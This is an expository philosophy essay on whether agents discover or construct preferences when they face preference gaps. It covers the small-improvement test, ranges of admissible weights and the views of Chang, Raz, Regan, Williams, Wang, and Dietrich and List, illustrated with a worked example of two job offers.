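# Are Preferences Discovered or Constructed? How Agents Settle Missing Preferences, and What That Means for Inferring Their Values

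## What it is to lack a preference, and what discovery and construction mean

A preference is an agent's ranking of one option above another, all things considered. People sometimes seem to lack a preference between two options without ranking them equally. Someone with two job offers, for example, can know a great deal about both, put neither above the other, and still not regard them as equal. Economists and decision theorists often assume instead that, for any two options they might face, people either prefer one or rank them equally. The person with two offers usually takes one of the jobs, and sometimes ends up preferring it. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether that person discovered a preference they already had or constructed a new one.

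### Preference, indifference and the gap

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. They are comparative because they rank one thing against another, whereas a person can like one thing on its own. They are subjective because they belong to somebody. "Maria prefers the law" describes Maria's attitude, while "the law is the better career" is meant to be true whatever she thinks. A preference also differs from a choice, since a person with a deadline has to take one of two jobs whether or not she ranks one above the other. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice and dropping mental states altogether, but economists have largely not followed him.

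Completeness is the assumption that, for any two options, the agent prefers the first, prefers the second, or is indifferent. An indifferent agent ranks the two options equally, so any improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. For example, most people are indifferent between two ten-pound notes, but would prefer either note if it came with an extra penny. A preference gap is a violation of completeness: a pair of options between which the agent has no preference and is not indifferent either.

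Many gaps in a person's preferences are harmless. Someone who knows which of five objects she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four. Other gaps are more troubling, and the same encyclopedia entry gives the example of comparing the destruction of the pyramids at Giza with the extinction of the giant panda. Some economists classify incomplete preferences as "bounded rationality", which suggests that the agent is defective or lacks information. Wang (2025) argues against this in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, using a case from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between joining the Free French and staying at home with his elderly mother. Even if the student could perfectly forecast how useful he would be in the war and how miserable she would be without him, the choice would seem just as hard. This argument appeals to intuition, and a minority of philosophers, the epistemicists,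 reject it because they think hard choices are always hard due to a lack of knowledge.

### The small-improvement test

An agent may answer "neither" when asked which of two options she prefers, whether she has a preference gap or is indifferent between them. The small-improvement test distinguishes the two cases.

1. Find two options, A and B, such that the agent prefers neither to the other.
2. Improve A slightly to get A+, and check that the agent prefers A+ to A.
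3. Ask whether the agent prefers A+ to B.
4. If she does not, she was never indifferent between A and B. Had she ranked them level, whatever ranks above A would rank above B as well.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the idea to a hint in Leonard Savage's work of 1954, then to a version that R. Duncan Luce published in 1958 and credited to Howard Raiffa, and to Ronald de Sousa in 1974. Joseph Raz later applied it to careers. A good life as a lawyer seems neither better nor worse than a good life as a clarinettist, and a slightly better life as a lawyer still does not seem better than the clarinettist's. In *Hard Choices* (2017), Ruth Chang, the philosopher who named the argument, imagines someone who finds lemon sorbet and apple pie delicious in such different ways that neither tastes better. For this person, whipped cream improves the pie but does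 not make it better than the sorbet. Raz and Chang ask which option is better, whereas the steps above concern what the agent prefers, but the reasoning has the same structure. Chang also cites a 2016 empirical study suggesting that people do make such judgments.

The test fails without step 2. In a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, a drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbours, though she can easily tell the first cup from the last. If the improvement to A were as faint as a grain of sugar, her failure to prefer A+ to B would not show whether she has a gap. Chang therefore makes the improvement bigger (two dollops, and some cinnamon) until the new pie is clearly better than the old one.

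Step 4 relies on transitivity, the principle that if an agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C. A defender of completeness can therefore insist that the agent was indifferent all along and conclude that her preferences are not transitive. The test shows only that her preferences violate at least one of the two principles. The case for keeping transitivity rests on independent arguments, such as the money-pump argument that a trader could take all the money of anyone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

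There are two other ways to accept transitivity and still deny that there is a gap. First, the agent may rank one option higher, or rank them level, without knowing it. Chang answers that people have authority over some comparisons, such as which dessert tastes better to them right now, so ignorance is an implausible explanation in those cases. This answer is strong for desserts but weaker for jobs, because nobody has that authority over how ten years in a law firm will suit them, and Chang only extrapolates from desserts to jobs. Second, "prefers" may be vague in the way "bald" is, with borderline cases in which it is neither true nor false that the agent prefers A. John Broome and others have defended this view of "better than".

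### Two jobs and a range of weights

For example, an agent has two job offers and cares about two things, pay and interest, each of which she scores out of ten. Job A scores 8 on pay and 4 on interest. Job B scores 5 on pay and 7 on interest. To compare the jobs overall, she needs a weight on pay, with the remainder going to interest, but her values only narrow that weight to between 0.4 and 0.6. The weights in this range are her admissible weights, meaning the trade-off rates between pay and interest that are consistent with her values.

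| Option | Overall score, weight on pay 0.4 | Overall score, weight on pay 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Job B (pay 5, interest 7) | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| Job A (pay 8, interest 4) | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Job A after a raise to 8.5 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Job A after a raise to 10 | 6.4 | 7.6 |

At a weight of 0.4, B is ahead of A by 6.2 to 5.6. At 0.6, A is ahead by 6.4 to 5.8. Her values rank neither job above the other, because they do not determine which weight to use. If the employer at A offers a modest raise that lifts its pay score to 8.5, A improves at every weight, but which job scores higher still depends on the weight. B leads by 6.2 to 5.8 at 0.4, and A leads by 6.7 to 5.8 at 0.6. This is a numerical example of the small-improvement test. A larger raise that lifted the pay score to 10 would put A ahead at both ends of the range, and also at every weight in between, because the difference between the two scores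 changes in a straight line as the weight moves.

If her weight were exactly 0.5, both jobs would score 6 and she would be indifferent between them. The modest raise would then put A ahead by 6.25 to 6. At that weight, A and B are level only when A's pay score is 8. When her weight instead ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, she has no preference at any pay score for A between 7 and 9.5.

Generalised, the rule is that the agent prefers one option to another when every admissible weighting ranks it higher. It comes from the literature on incomplete preferences. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, studied agents who satisfy the standard axioms for choice under risk except completeness. Standard theory represents an agent's preferences by one utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a score. Dubra and colleagues proved that without completeness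 a set of such functions does the work: the agent ranks one gamble at least as high as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected score. Each weight between 0.4 and 0.6 is one such function for the two jobs. (Their version tolerates ties, so that at a pay score of exactly 9.5, where A draws level with B at one end of the range and wins everywhere else, A already counts as preferred.)

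The theorem concerns the pattern of an agent's rankings. It does not imply that she has a range of weights in her head, just as ordinary utility theory does not imply that people consult a utility function. The scores are also an idealisation, since nobody can measure how interesting a job is.

The rival accounts of settling can all use the range, because the arithmetic is the same whether it represents uncertainty or vagueness. Some of them read it as uncertainty, meaning that she has one true weight and does not know it. On the vagueness reading, each weight is one permissible way of making her values precise. If she were unsure of her weight, thought every value from 0.4 to 0.6 equally likely, and went by the average, she would act on a weight of 0.5, and the modest raise would decide the matter for her. If it does not, then either she is not uncertain in that sense or she is not averaging.

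### Three questions in one

Settling a preference means going from having no preference to having one without learning new facts about the options. An agent who comes to prefer job A after learning that job B's firm is about to close has not settled a preference. For Wang, an agent settles a preference through deliberation, with what she knows held constant, which differs from picking arbitrarily. Picking seems fine when choosing between a weekend in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but tossing a coin seems wrong for Sartre's student.

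The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences distinguishes three kinds of incompleteness, which partly answers whether people discover or construct the preferences they settle. Some incompleteness can be resolved in exactly one way, typically because the person has a complete ranking but has not reflected enough to find it. Some can be resolved in several ways, and the outcome is then undetermined. Some, as with the pyramids and the panda, may not be resolvable at all. Resolving the first kind sounds like discovery and resolving the second sounds like construction, but "undetermined" could mean that no answer is stored, that no answer is the right one, or that nobody could have predicted the answer. Much of the dispute comes from confusing these meanings.

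One question, about the mind, is whether somebody who reports a preference retrieves a comparison she had already made or computes it on the spot. Psychological evidence bears on this most directly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the human ratings that developers use to train AI systems, summarises decades of this evidence. It includes Paul Slovic's 1995 conclusion that people build preferences from whatever considerations seem relevant when asked, rather than revealing complete orderings they already had.

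Another question is whether anything independent of the settling makes the result right or wrong. The candidates are the agent's existing attitudes and the actual value of the options. A further question is whether an observer could have predicted which way she would go.

An agent's values can settle a preference before she works it out, just as a long division problem has an answer before anyone computes it. For example, a job-seeker whose weight on pay is exactly 0.55 may never have compared her two offers. She has no stored preference to retrieve and must work one out, but her values already fix the result (A by 6.2 to 5.9), and anyone who knew her weight and her scores could have told her.

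Suppose the agent with the range from 0.4 to 0.6 tossed a coin last month, it came up A, and she has ranked A first ever since. Asked today, she recalls that ranking without thinking it through again. But before the toss, neither her values nor, we can assume, the merits of the jobs favoured A. Or suppose she reliably comes to favour the job whose offer letter she opens first. Her sister, who knows this and has seen the post arrive, can confidently predict her choice. The prediction relies on a quirk about the order of the letters, which is not an attitude towards either job. If the letters had come in the other order, her choice would have been no more or less correct.

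There can also be a right answer that no observer could have predicted. Suppose the real value of the two jobs fixes the right weight at 0.45, so that B is better by 6.1 to 5.8, and that she could learn this only through long reflection of her own. B was then the right answer before she reached it, though no observer could have known that. Whether a prediction succeeds or fails is therefore poor evidence about whether there was a right answer.

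The terms "discovered" and "constructed" are most useful when they distinguish whether there was a correct answer before the agent reached one. In this sense, a preference is discovered if the agent's attitudes or the value of the options fixed its content before she arrived at it. It is constructed if only the process of asking, deliberating, choosing or committing fixed its content. The job-seeker with a weight of 0.55 therefore discovers her preference even though she computes it, and the coin-tosser has constructed hers even though she now remembers it.

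Four kinds of account differ on what happens to the range of weights. On objectivist accounts, the value of the jobs already determines which weights are right, and the agent narrows the range by finding out which they are. On subjectivist accounts, her own attitudes narrow the range, either because she sees on reflection what they already implied or because she revises them. On Chang's account, the range stays the same, and the agent creates a further reason for one job by committing to some feature of it. On deflationary accounts, the range also stays the same, but she creates no further reason and simply takes one of the jobs.

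Chang would put her own view differently, because she holds that such options are on a par, a fourth way for two things to compare besides better, worse and equal, and she denies that parity is just a spread of weights. In this denial, she is rejecting the step from a model that picks out the right cases to a claim about what parity is. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (2005), she observes that "not blue, green, orange" and so on through the other colours picks out red without telling anyone what it is to be red. That paper also argues that parity does not fit any scheme that gives each option an interval of values instead of a single number, but such a scheme is different from a range of weights on several considerations. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, she includes among the ways to model parity a set of permissible rankings in which some put A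 on top and others put B.

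## Objectivist accounts, on which one finds out which option is better

On an objectivist account, a preference can be right or mistaken, depending on which option is better. A person who prefers job A to job B is right if A is the better job and mistaken if B is, much as someone can be right or mistaken about which of two bridges is longer. Settling a preference then resembles forming a judgement. The agent can't at first say which job is better, so she thinks about the merits of each and arrives at an answer that was correct or incorrect before she reached it.

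### Preferring as judging

Hausman (2012), in *Constructing Preferences*, treats preferences as total comparative evaluations, which take in everything that counts for or against the alternatives. These evaluations are hard to make because the agent has to identify the alternatives and their properties, weigh the considerations on each side, trace how her actions lead to outcomes, and work out how probable and how valuable those outcomes are. She can go wrong at any of these steps. For example, someone who prefers one job for its interesting projects has a badly founded preference if the firm gives all of those projects to senior staff. Preferences, like judgements, are therefore open to rational criticism, and Hausman concludes that economists should model how people form their preferences.

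By "constructing", Hausman means working an evaluation out, so a preference that an agent constructs in his sense may still be a discovered one.

Hausman's account does not by itself entail objectivism. A critic can fault a preference for resting on a false forecast without assuming that the merits of the two jobs fix the right trade-off between pay and interest. A subjectivist could accept everything on Hausman's list and still say that the value of an outcome depends on what the agent cares about. The objectivist adds that pay and interest matter to some degree whatever weight the agent is inclined to give them. In *Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) likewise starts by assuming that facts about the value of actions constitute the reasons for and against them. Objectivists disagree about how often those facts pick out a single option.

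### One option is always better, or the two are equal

The philosopher Donald Regan holds the strongest version of this view. According to Chang's *Introduction* to a 1997 collection that includes his paper, Regan argues that one of the three standard relations (better, worse or equally good) always holds between two items. That makes him an epistemicist about hard choices.

Elson, in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?*, notes that Regan defends the view for goodness as the philosopher G. E. Moore understood it. Moore held that goodness is a property that natural science cannot study, and Regan's *How to Be a Moorean* (2003) sets out to explain how a philosophically informed person could still agree with him. If goodness is a single property that things have more or less of, comparing two careers is like comparing two weights, and it is natural to expect that there is an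 answer even when nobody can tell what it is.

Comparatives other than "better" give the view some support. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, point out that any two things with a length, a weight or an age can be compared as more, less or equal in that respect, so "better" would be unusual if it behaved differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers argue natural language allows no exceptions to this pattern. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, respond with an imaginary society in which social standing depends only on the family tree. Ancestors stand higher than their descendants, and two people stand level only if they have the same ancestors. Two cousins then stand neither higher than, lower than nor level with each other, even though nobody lacks any information about them.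 The example shows that a comparative can leave some pairs unranked without any ignorance or vagueness, but it doesn't show that "better" is such a comparative.

Regan's view also fits the small-improvement test. If the correct weight on pay is 0.45, the modest raise lifts A only to about 6.0, still below B's 6.1. An agent who doesn't know the correct weight cannot tell that B is better, either before or after the raise. She may say that neither job is better, but she is entitled to say only that she can't tell which one is.

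But the raise should decide the choice for someone who is merely uncertain and goes by the average weight. An epistemicist must also claim either that people facing hard choices are too unsure to assign probabilities to the possible weights, or that they are irrational to ignore the raise.

Chang's argument from first-person authority concerns a case where you seem to have nothing left to find out. *Hard Choices* uses the example of comparing the taste of sorbet and pie. If you are functioning normally, your own judgement determines, within a margin of error, which tastes better to you right now. If you judge that neither does, and still judge so after cream has improved the pie, no expert could correct you. Chang makes the same argument about a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches, so it is not limited to trivial cases.

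An epistemicist can reply that the margin of error is wider than Chang allows. You can detect the difference the cream makes when you compare pie with pie, but you may be much worse at comparing pie with sorbet, because the two tastes have so little in common. The sorbet could then be slightly better than the pie without your noticing, and still be better after the cream is added. This reply is strained for desserts, because if you attend carefully and still can't detect a difference in how two things taste to you now, it is hard to see what the difference would be. But Regan could concede the dessert case, since his thesis is about goodness, and still maintain the thesis for careers.

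Chang (2012), in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, largely grants this. She calls her grounds "by no means conclusive" and accepts that choices over which people have first-person authority are uncommon and may only be exceptions to a rule. For choices like careers she relies on practical certainty, which is enough confidence to act on given the stakes. Someone on the way to the bus stop may be practically certain that she turned off the kitchen lights, but need more confidence to be practically certain that she turned off the gas stove. Chang argues that if practical certainty were always impossible in hard choices, people might as well toss a coin instead of agonising. If it is possible, nothing rules out in advance that a person could be practically certain that her reasons favour neither option.

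Neither half of this argument refutes Regan. An epistemicist has a reason not to toss the coin, because careful thought can lower the risk of a bad mistake even if it never produces certainty. And even if a verdict of "neither" is possible, it may never be correct.

The epistemicist has a more serious problem explaining what could make 0.45 the right weight when 0.46 fits everything anyone can say about pay and interest equally well. Andersson and Herlitz observe that studying the alternatives or consulting experts would not tell Sartre's student whether patriotic duties matter more than filial ones. The epistemicist can coherently insist that there is an answer nobody can reach. But then the student who ends up with a preference did not get it by finding the answer, so objectivism loses much of what made it attractive as an account of how agents settle missing preferences.

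### Reasons that leave several options open

Joseph Raz agrees that reasons come from the value of the options, but denies that they usually single one out. In *Incommensurability and agency*, Raz (1999) compares a rationalist conception of human agency, on which people typically do what they believe the strongest reason supports, with a classical conception, which he favours. On the classical conception, reasons typically rule out some options, and the person chooses among the rest, which Raz calls rationally eligible. An option is eligible if no other option is better. Elson imagines five takeaway restaurants in Reading that are better than all the others in town. None of the five is better than another, and no two are equally good. Only these five are eligible.

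A rationalist can cope with ties. Two identical tins of beans both have as much support as anything else on the shelf, so whoever takes one is still doing what the strongest reason supports. She can also treat an occasional pair of options that are neither better, worse nor equal as an anomaly. Raz therefore needs such pairs to be common, and Elson reconstructs the argument for this in four steps:

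1. Desires do not provide reasons.
2. Only desires could plausibly close the gaps that other reasons leave.
3. So reasons normally leave several options that are neither better, worse nor equal to one another.
4. This supports the classical conception of agency.

For the two jobs, step 1 means that A's higher pay counts in its favour, but the agent's wanting A adds nothing. Step 2 is plausible because there is no set rate for trading pay against interesting work. The strengths of her desires for each could have set a single rate, but step 1 rules that out. Whether "normally" is justified in step 3 also depends on how often people face such trade-offs. Elson's example of house hunters choosing between a small place near work, a bigger one further away and one that needs repairs suggests that such trade-offs are common.

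Subjectivists reject step 1 because they think an agent's desires can give her reasons. Epistemicists reject step 2 because they think the values already have an exchange rate, so desires are not needed to supply one. Elson rejects step 3, arguing that it is often vague which option is better. The argument is therefore strongest against rationalists who already accept that values conflict without a fixed exchange rate, and it has little force against Regan.

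If reasons leave both jobs eligible, something still has to explain why the agent takes A. The rationalist, as Raz describes the view, worries that without a reason to prefer A to B, the agent's choice would be a mystery even to her, like something that merely happened to her. Raz replies that her reasons explain part of what she does and her will explains the rest. According to Bridges (2023), in *Beyond 'Rationalism'*, Raz offers one idea about how the will does this, which is that people have wants in a "thick" sense. These wants are attachments that reason does not require but that may fit the reasons people have. Raz thought the subject needed much more work.

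Bridges accepts that reasons rarely single out one option but denies that something else must account for the choice. If a woman says that she drove downtown to get a haircut, she has explained why she drove there. Her explanation can be complete whether or not she can also say why she didn't take the train. Similarly, the agent who takes job A for the pay has acted for a reason even if nothing explains why the pay moved her more than the interesting work in job B.

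Her resulting preference depends on how she chose. If she just took one of the eligible jobs, she still has a preference gap. If a thick want moved her, she may now rank A first, all things considered. She discovered that preference if the want was there before she began deliberating, as with a long-standing attachment to the city where A is based. She constructed it if the want arose only as she made up her mind. In neither case was her preference determined by the value of the jobs, and she would be wrong to believe that A is the better job. Raz therefore needs to allow that someone can prefer an option without judging it better, which makes preferring unlike judging in this respect.

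### Opposite preferences that are both permissible

Hájek and Rabinowicz adopt the fitting-attitude analysis of value, on which A is better than B exactly when people ought to prefer A to B. Sometimes there is no preference that people ought to have, and then opposite preferences can both be permissible.

In one model, each admissible way of weighing the relevant considerations produces one permissible ranking of the options. Option A is better than option B if every permissible ranking puts A above B. The two are equally good if every permissible ranking ranks them equally. If the permissible rankings differ on how A and B compare, the two are incommensurable.

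In the example of the two jobs, the range from 0.4 to 0.6 now represents the weights that the value of pay and of interest permits anyone to use, rather than the weights that one agent's own values leave open. Job A comes first on some of these weights and job B on others, so the jobs are incommensurable. A woman with a definite weight of 0.55 prefers A, her colleague with a weight of 0.42 prefers B, and neither is making a mistake or has a preference gap. Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest thinking of a person who does have a gap as undecided between several complete rankings.

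The model also allows for degrees. If every weight in the range counts equally, the share of weights that put A ahead grows steadily with the salary:

| A's score for pay | Share of admissible weights that put A ahead of B |
|---|---|
| 8 | 50% |
| 8.5 | 69% |
| 9 | 86% |
| 9.4 | 97% |
| 10 | 100% |

When the share is close to but below 100%, Hájek and Rabinowicz call A "almost better" than B. In their example, it is very hard to say whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius, somewhat easier to compare Einstein with Chopin, easier still with Schumann, and easy with Salieri. Unlike the small-improvement test alone, these degrees explain why the modest raise can strengthen the case for job A without settling the matter.

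Hájek and Rabinowicz allow some rankings to count for more than others, and they choose the weights to fit the value judgements they already accept. The percentages therefore represent those judgements and are not independent evidence for them.

Treating "almost better" as "better" would also be a mistake. Suppose there are four options and three permissible rankings, from best to worst: 3-2-1-4, 2-1-4-3 and 1-4-3-2. Two of the three rankings put option 2 above option 1, two put 3 above 2, and two put 4 above 3, but all three put 1 above 4. If someone moved from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4, a majority of the rankings would favor each move, yet she would end up with something worse than she started with. Hájek and Rabinowicz show that in longer sequences the majority favoring each move can be arbitrarily close to unanimity.

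Some philosophers use the same rankings to represent vagueness. Hájek and Rabinowicz prefer their own reading because they think people are free, within limits, to weigh considerations differently, but they do not claim to refute the vagueness reading. Their model does not describe how an undecided person comes to adopt one permissible ranking instead of another.

### What there is to find out

On Regan's view, the agent with two offers is looking for a definite answer, such as that B is better by 6.1 to 5.8. If she ends up preferring A, she has made an error, however carefully she thought about it. On Raz's view, she can find out which jobs are eligible. If A scored only 6 for pay, B would be ahead at every admissible weight and A would be ineligible. With A's pay score at 8, both jobs are eligible, and their merits do not determine which she should take. On Hájek and Rabinowicz's model,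 she can also learn how much of the range of admissible weights puts each job ahead, and where that range ends.

She can be wrong about where the range ends. She may at first think that any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is reasonable, then realise that she was impressed by the size of the salary itself, beyond what the money would do for her, and conclude that no weight above 0.48 is defensible. B is ahead at every remaining weight, so she has discovered that B is better without learning any new fact about the jobs. Some gaps may close this way even if Regan is wrong about the rest. But if she still finds the whole range reasonable after reflection, the value of the jobs permits either preference, and whichever one she forms has to come from her.

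## Subjectivist accounts, on which one works out or changes what one wants

On a subjectivist account, what an agent has reason to prefer depends on what she wants or cares about. Subjectivists think the merits of the two jobs give her a reason only if she cares about them, so they expect those merits to leave her choice open. She has to look to her own attitudes for an answer, and subjectivists disagree about whether the answer is already there to find.

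### Deliberating from the motives one has

Bernard Williams (1981), in *Internal and external reasons*, distinguishes two readings of the claim that someone has a reason to do something. On the internal reading, the claim is true only if doing it would serve some motive the person has. On the external reading, it can be true whatever their motives are. Williams's example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story, whose family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and clear thinking about what he cares about would not lead him to enlist. Williams allows that his family could sensibly call him selfish or inconsiderate. But if they call him irrational, they need to explain how he could have reasoned his way to wanting to enlist, and he had no motive from which he could do so. Williams concludes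 that external claims about reasons are false, incoherent or a misleading way of saying something else.

The philosopher John McDowell replied that upbringing, or something like a conversion, can lead someone to appreciate a reason that was there all along, without reasoning from earlier motives. An objectivist can therefore accept that Owen could not reason his way to enlisting and still say that he is missing something.

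Williams counts much more than desires among a person's motives. He includes loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways. He also thinks people can be wrong about their own reasons. Someone who wants a gin and tonic, and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin, has no reason to mix himself a drink from it, although he thinks he has. Deliberation can correct such mistakes, and Williams lets it do several other things:

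- find the most convenient or pleasant way of getting something the person wants
- fit desires together by ordering them in time, such as earning money for five years and then moving to more interesting work
- work out which of two conflicting desires matters more to the person, without assuming that both are desires for some amount of the same thing
- make a vague aim specific, as when someone who wants an entertaining evening decides what would make it entertaining
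- imagine an outcome concretely enough to lose the desire for it, or to acquire a new one.

An agent can close a preference gap by making an aim more specific, even if her weights stay the same. Job A has so far scored 4 for interest and job B 7, but "interest" is vague. Suppose she decides that what she wants from interesting work is to learn a craft from people who are good at it. Given what she already knew about who would train her at each firm, A now scores 6 for interest and B still scores 7. This puts A ahead by 6.8 to 6.2 if pay has a weight of 0.4, and by 7.2 to 5.8 if the weight is 0.6.

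She discovered this preference if her other attitudes already implied that interesting work meant learning a craft, and constructed it if they fitted "plenty of variety" equally well. Williams doesn't think there is always a fact about which of these happened. He describes an "essential indeterminacy" in what counts as rational deliberation, because practical reasoning relies on imagination and shades into inspiration and conversion. *The indeterminacy of desire and practical reason* gives this claim a qualified defence, attributing the indeterminacy partly to deliberation being guided by imagination rather than rules. Accepting that all reasons are internal therefore leaves open whether people discover their preferences or construct them.

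### Finding out what one already wants

People often say they discovered that they had never really wanted something they had spent years pursuing. John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024), in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, take this literally. On their view, the brain produces reward signals, which people experience roughly as things feeling good or bad and treat as evidence about their own values. A reward is not itself a value, just as a glimpse of a dog is not a dog. The beliefs people form about their values from this evidence can be mistaken.

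Wentworth and Lorell explain what these beliefs are about by comparing values to a "squirgle", an imaginary object in a computer-generated video. No squirgle exists, but a viewer can still predict that a shiny spot on it will be there later, or notice a scratch she had missed. It makes sense to talk about the squirgle as long as treating the images as pictures of a single object helps her predict them and summarise them compactly. Similarly, a person has values to the extent that one consistent way of valuing things would compactly summarise her reward signals. They acknowledge that whether people's reward signals can be summarised this way is an empirical question, and that the answer might be no.

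They use the same standard to distinguish learning about one's values from changing them. Someone who thinks she values power may get a chance to gain it by stepping on other people, and feel far more squeamish than she expected. If she would have felt the same way at any earlier time, she was wrong about her values and they haven't changed. Pregnancy and ageing, however, can alter a person's reward signals for years, so that an earlier and a later set of values summarise those signals better than a single set does. Wentworth and Lorell treat a drug rush as unreliable evidence of what someone values. A person who knows what drugs do can discount the rush, just as a viewer whose screen goes half blue blames the television.

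On this account, the agent with two offers could spend a few days imagining that she had accepted A, then a few days imagining that she had accepted B, and compare how she felt. She could also toss a coin and notice her reaction. If it comes up A and she is disappointed, she has some evidence that she wanted B. The evidence is weak, though, because people can dislike giving up either of two good things, so she might have been just as disappointed if the coin had come up B.

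Her feelings might also fit a weight of 0.45 and a weight of 0.55 equally well, however long she attends to them. By Wentworth and Lorell's standard, there would then be no fact about which weight is hers, since neither summarises her reward signals better. Their account therefore explains how introspection can close some gaps, but it also allows for gaps that introspection can't close.

Commenters on the essay raised a different problem. One imagined a child whose friends prize hard work and who comes to feel good about doing her duty. If her parents had encouraged her to solve puzzles, she might instead have learned to feel good about flashes of insight. In either case, her reward signals would be accurate evidence of her values, but she could not tell from them whether to endorse those values. Another commenter pointed out that some drug users say they love the drug and do not think it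 interferes with what they want. If so, whether a feeling counts as evidence or as interference depends partly on the person's attitude towards it.

Looking only at reward may also miss some of what a person values. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (2024), argues that people's values show up in how they divide up the possibilities they consider, as well as in the rewards they assign to outcomes or the expected values they assign to actions. For example, someone who sorts jobs by prestige before asking how much she would enjoy any of them has already revealed something about what she values.

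### Changing what one wants

In his 1945 lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Sartre described a student who had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. The student wanted to avenge his elder brother, who had died in the German offensive of 1940, but his mother had separated from his father and he was her only comfort. Sartre thought the student could not decide by consulting his feelings, because he could say that he loved his mother enough to stay with her only once he had stayed.

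This challenges the idea that people can learn what they want from felt reward. Wentworth and Lorell could reply that the student has plenty of evidence that he loves his mother, such as his distress when he imagines leaving. But he already knows that he loves her and that he wants to fight. He needs to know which matters more to him, and his feelings may not be precise enough to settle that until he acts.

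Wang, in *An internalist approach to hard choices*, agrees with Williams that reasons depend on desires and draws a conclusion about how people settle missing preferences. The argument has five steps:

1. In a hard choice, the agent has no more reason to choose one option than the other.
2. Her reasons depend on her desires.
3. So she desires neither option more than the other, although she doesn't desire them equally.
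4. To settle the choice by deliberating, she has to come to have more reason for one option.
5. So she has to come to desire one of them more.

Someone who thinks people discover their desires would object to step 3, because an agent may already want one job more than the other before she finds out which. Wang's argument works only if she has no preference, rather than one she doesn't know about.

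Wang models how the agent's desires could change using Hájek and Rabinowicz's permissible rankings, but each ranking now reflects one way of combining the agent's own desires. The agent settles the choice by moderating the strength of those desires. For the two jobs, she might let her desire for interesting work weaken until no weight on pay below 0.52 is admissible to her. Job A then leads by 6.08 to 5.96 at a weight of 0.52 and by more at every higher weight in her range, so she can choose it without arriving at an exact weight.

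In Wang's view, if Sartre's student decided to fight after deliberating in this way, he would have remade himself. His preference would be constructed, because nothing about him favoured fighting before he changed. Someone who tosses a coin and sticks with the result also constructs a preference, but the student's change goes further. He would now care more about his country and less about his duties at home, so he would make many later choices differently.

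It is hard to say what guides him while he changes. Suppose he weakens his attachment to his mother because he wants above all to be brave. That desire was already one of his motives, and it may have favoured fighting all along, in which case he discovered his preference after all. If no desire guides him, the process starts to look as arbitrary as a coin toss. Most plausibly, his desires guide him only in part. They might rule out some changes, such as becoming indifferent to his mother, without determining which of the others he makes. But then part of the outcome remains arbitrary, and Wang needs to explain why it matters that the student arrived at it by deliberating.

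One practical worry is that people can't strengthen or weaken a desire at will, though they can influence it indirectly. Williams observed that imagining an outcome in detail can create or destroy a desire, and people have some control over what they imagine. A student who read news of the war every evening would probably come to feel a stronger desire to join the Free French.

Wang prefers this account to Chang's. He argues that, on Chang's account, a mistake can sometimes turn what people merely desire to do into what they ought to do. A critic might make a similar complaint about people who acquire reasons by adjusting their desires.

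### Which properties of the options matter

A preference gap can also close because the agent starts to care about a feature she had not considered. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) models preferences using properties that each option either has or lacks. At any time, the agent forms her preferences by focusing on only some of these properties, the "motivationally salient" ones. She has a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties, and she ranks two options as this relation ranks their combinations of salient properties.

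Let M be the set of salient properties, and let M(x) be the set of properties in M that option x has. The agent ranks x at least as high as y exactly when her weighing relation ranks M(x) at least as high as M(y).

For example, someone choosing a cake might have a weighing relation that puts "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy", then "sweet", then neither. If both properties are salient, she prefers a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet cake that isn't healthy. If only sweetness is salient, she prefers the sweet one. Her preference has reversed without any change in her weighing relation.

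Dietrich and List justify the model with two assumptions. An agent is indifferent between options that have the same salient properties, and her preference between two options doesn't change when a property that neither of them has becomes salient. They prove that an agent satisfies both assumptions exactly when a single weighing relation generates her preferences in every motivational state. (The proof requires that if two sets of properties can each be salient, the set of properties they share can be salient too.)

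This model uses properties where the earlier example used scores, so the two jobs need new descriptions. Suppose A pays well and is in the city where the agent's sister lives, while B is interesting. Dietrich and List mostly work with complete preferences, but they note that their approach also allows incomplete ones. So suppose the agent's weighing relation does not rank "pays well" against "interesting", but does rank "pays well and near her sister" above "interesting". It also ranks either good property above having none.

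| Salient properties | What counts for A | What counts for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and interest | Pays well | Interesting | Preference gap |
| Pay only | Pays well | Nothing | Prefers A |
| Interest only | Nothing | Interesting | Prefers B |
| Pay, interest and being near her sister | Pays well, near her sister | Interesting | Prefers A |

In the last row, she has settled her preference without learning anything new about the jobs. She always knew where her sister lived, but that had not yet affected how she compared the offers. She would also come to prefer A if she stopped thinking about whether the work was interesting. Dietrich and List mention the sociologist Richard Titmuss's comparison of paid and voluntary blood donation, which suggested that paying people can make them overlook the good they do for others. A preference can therefore come from paying attention to more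 of what matters or to less of it.

The weighing relation existed before she deliberated, but it only determines what she would prefer given each set of salient properties. If being near her sister already mattered to her and she had overlooked it, she discovered her preference for A. If a chance phone call made it matter, and a different call would have drawn her attention to something that favoured B, her preference is closer to constructed.

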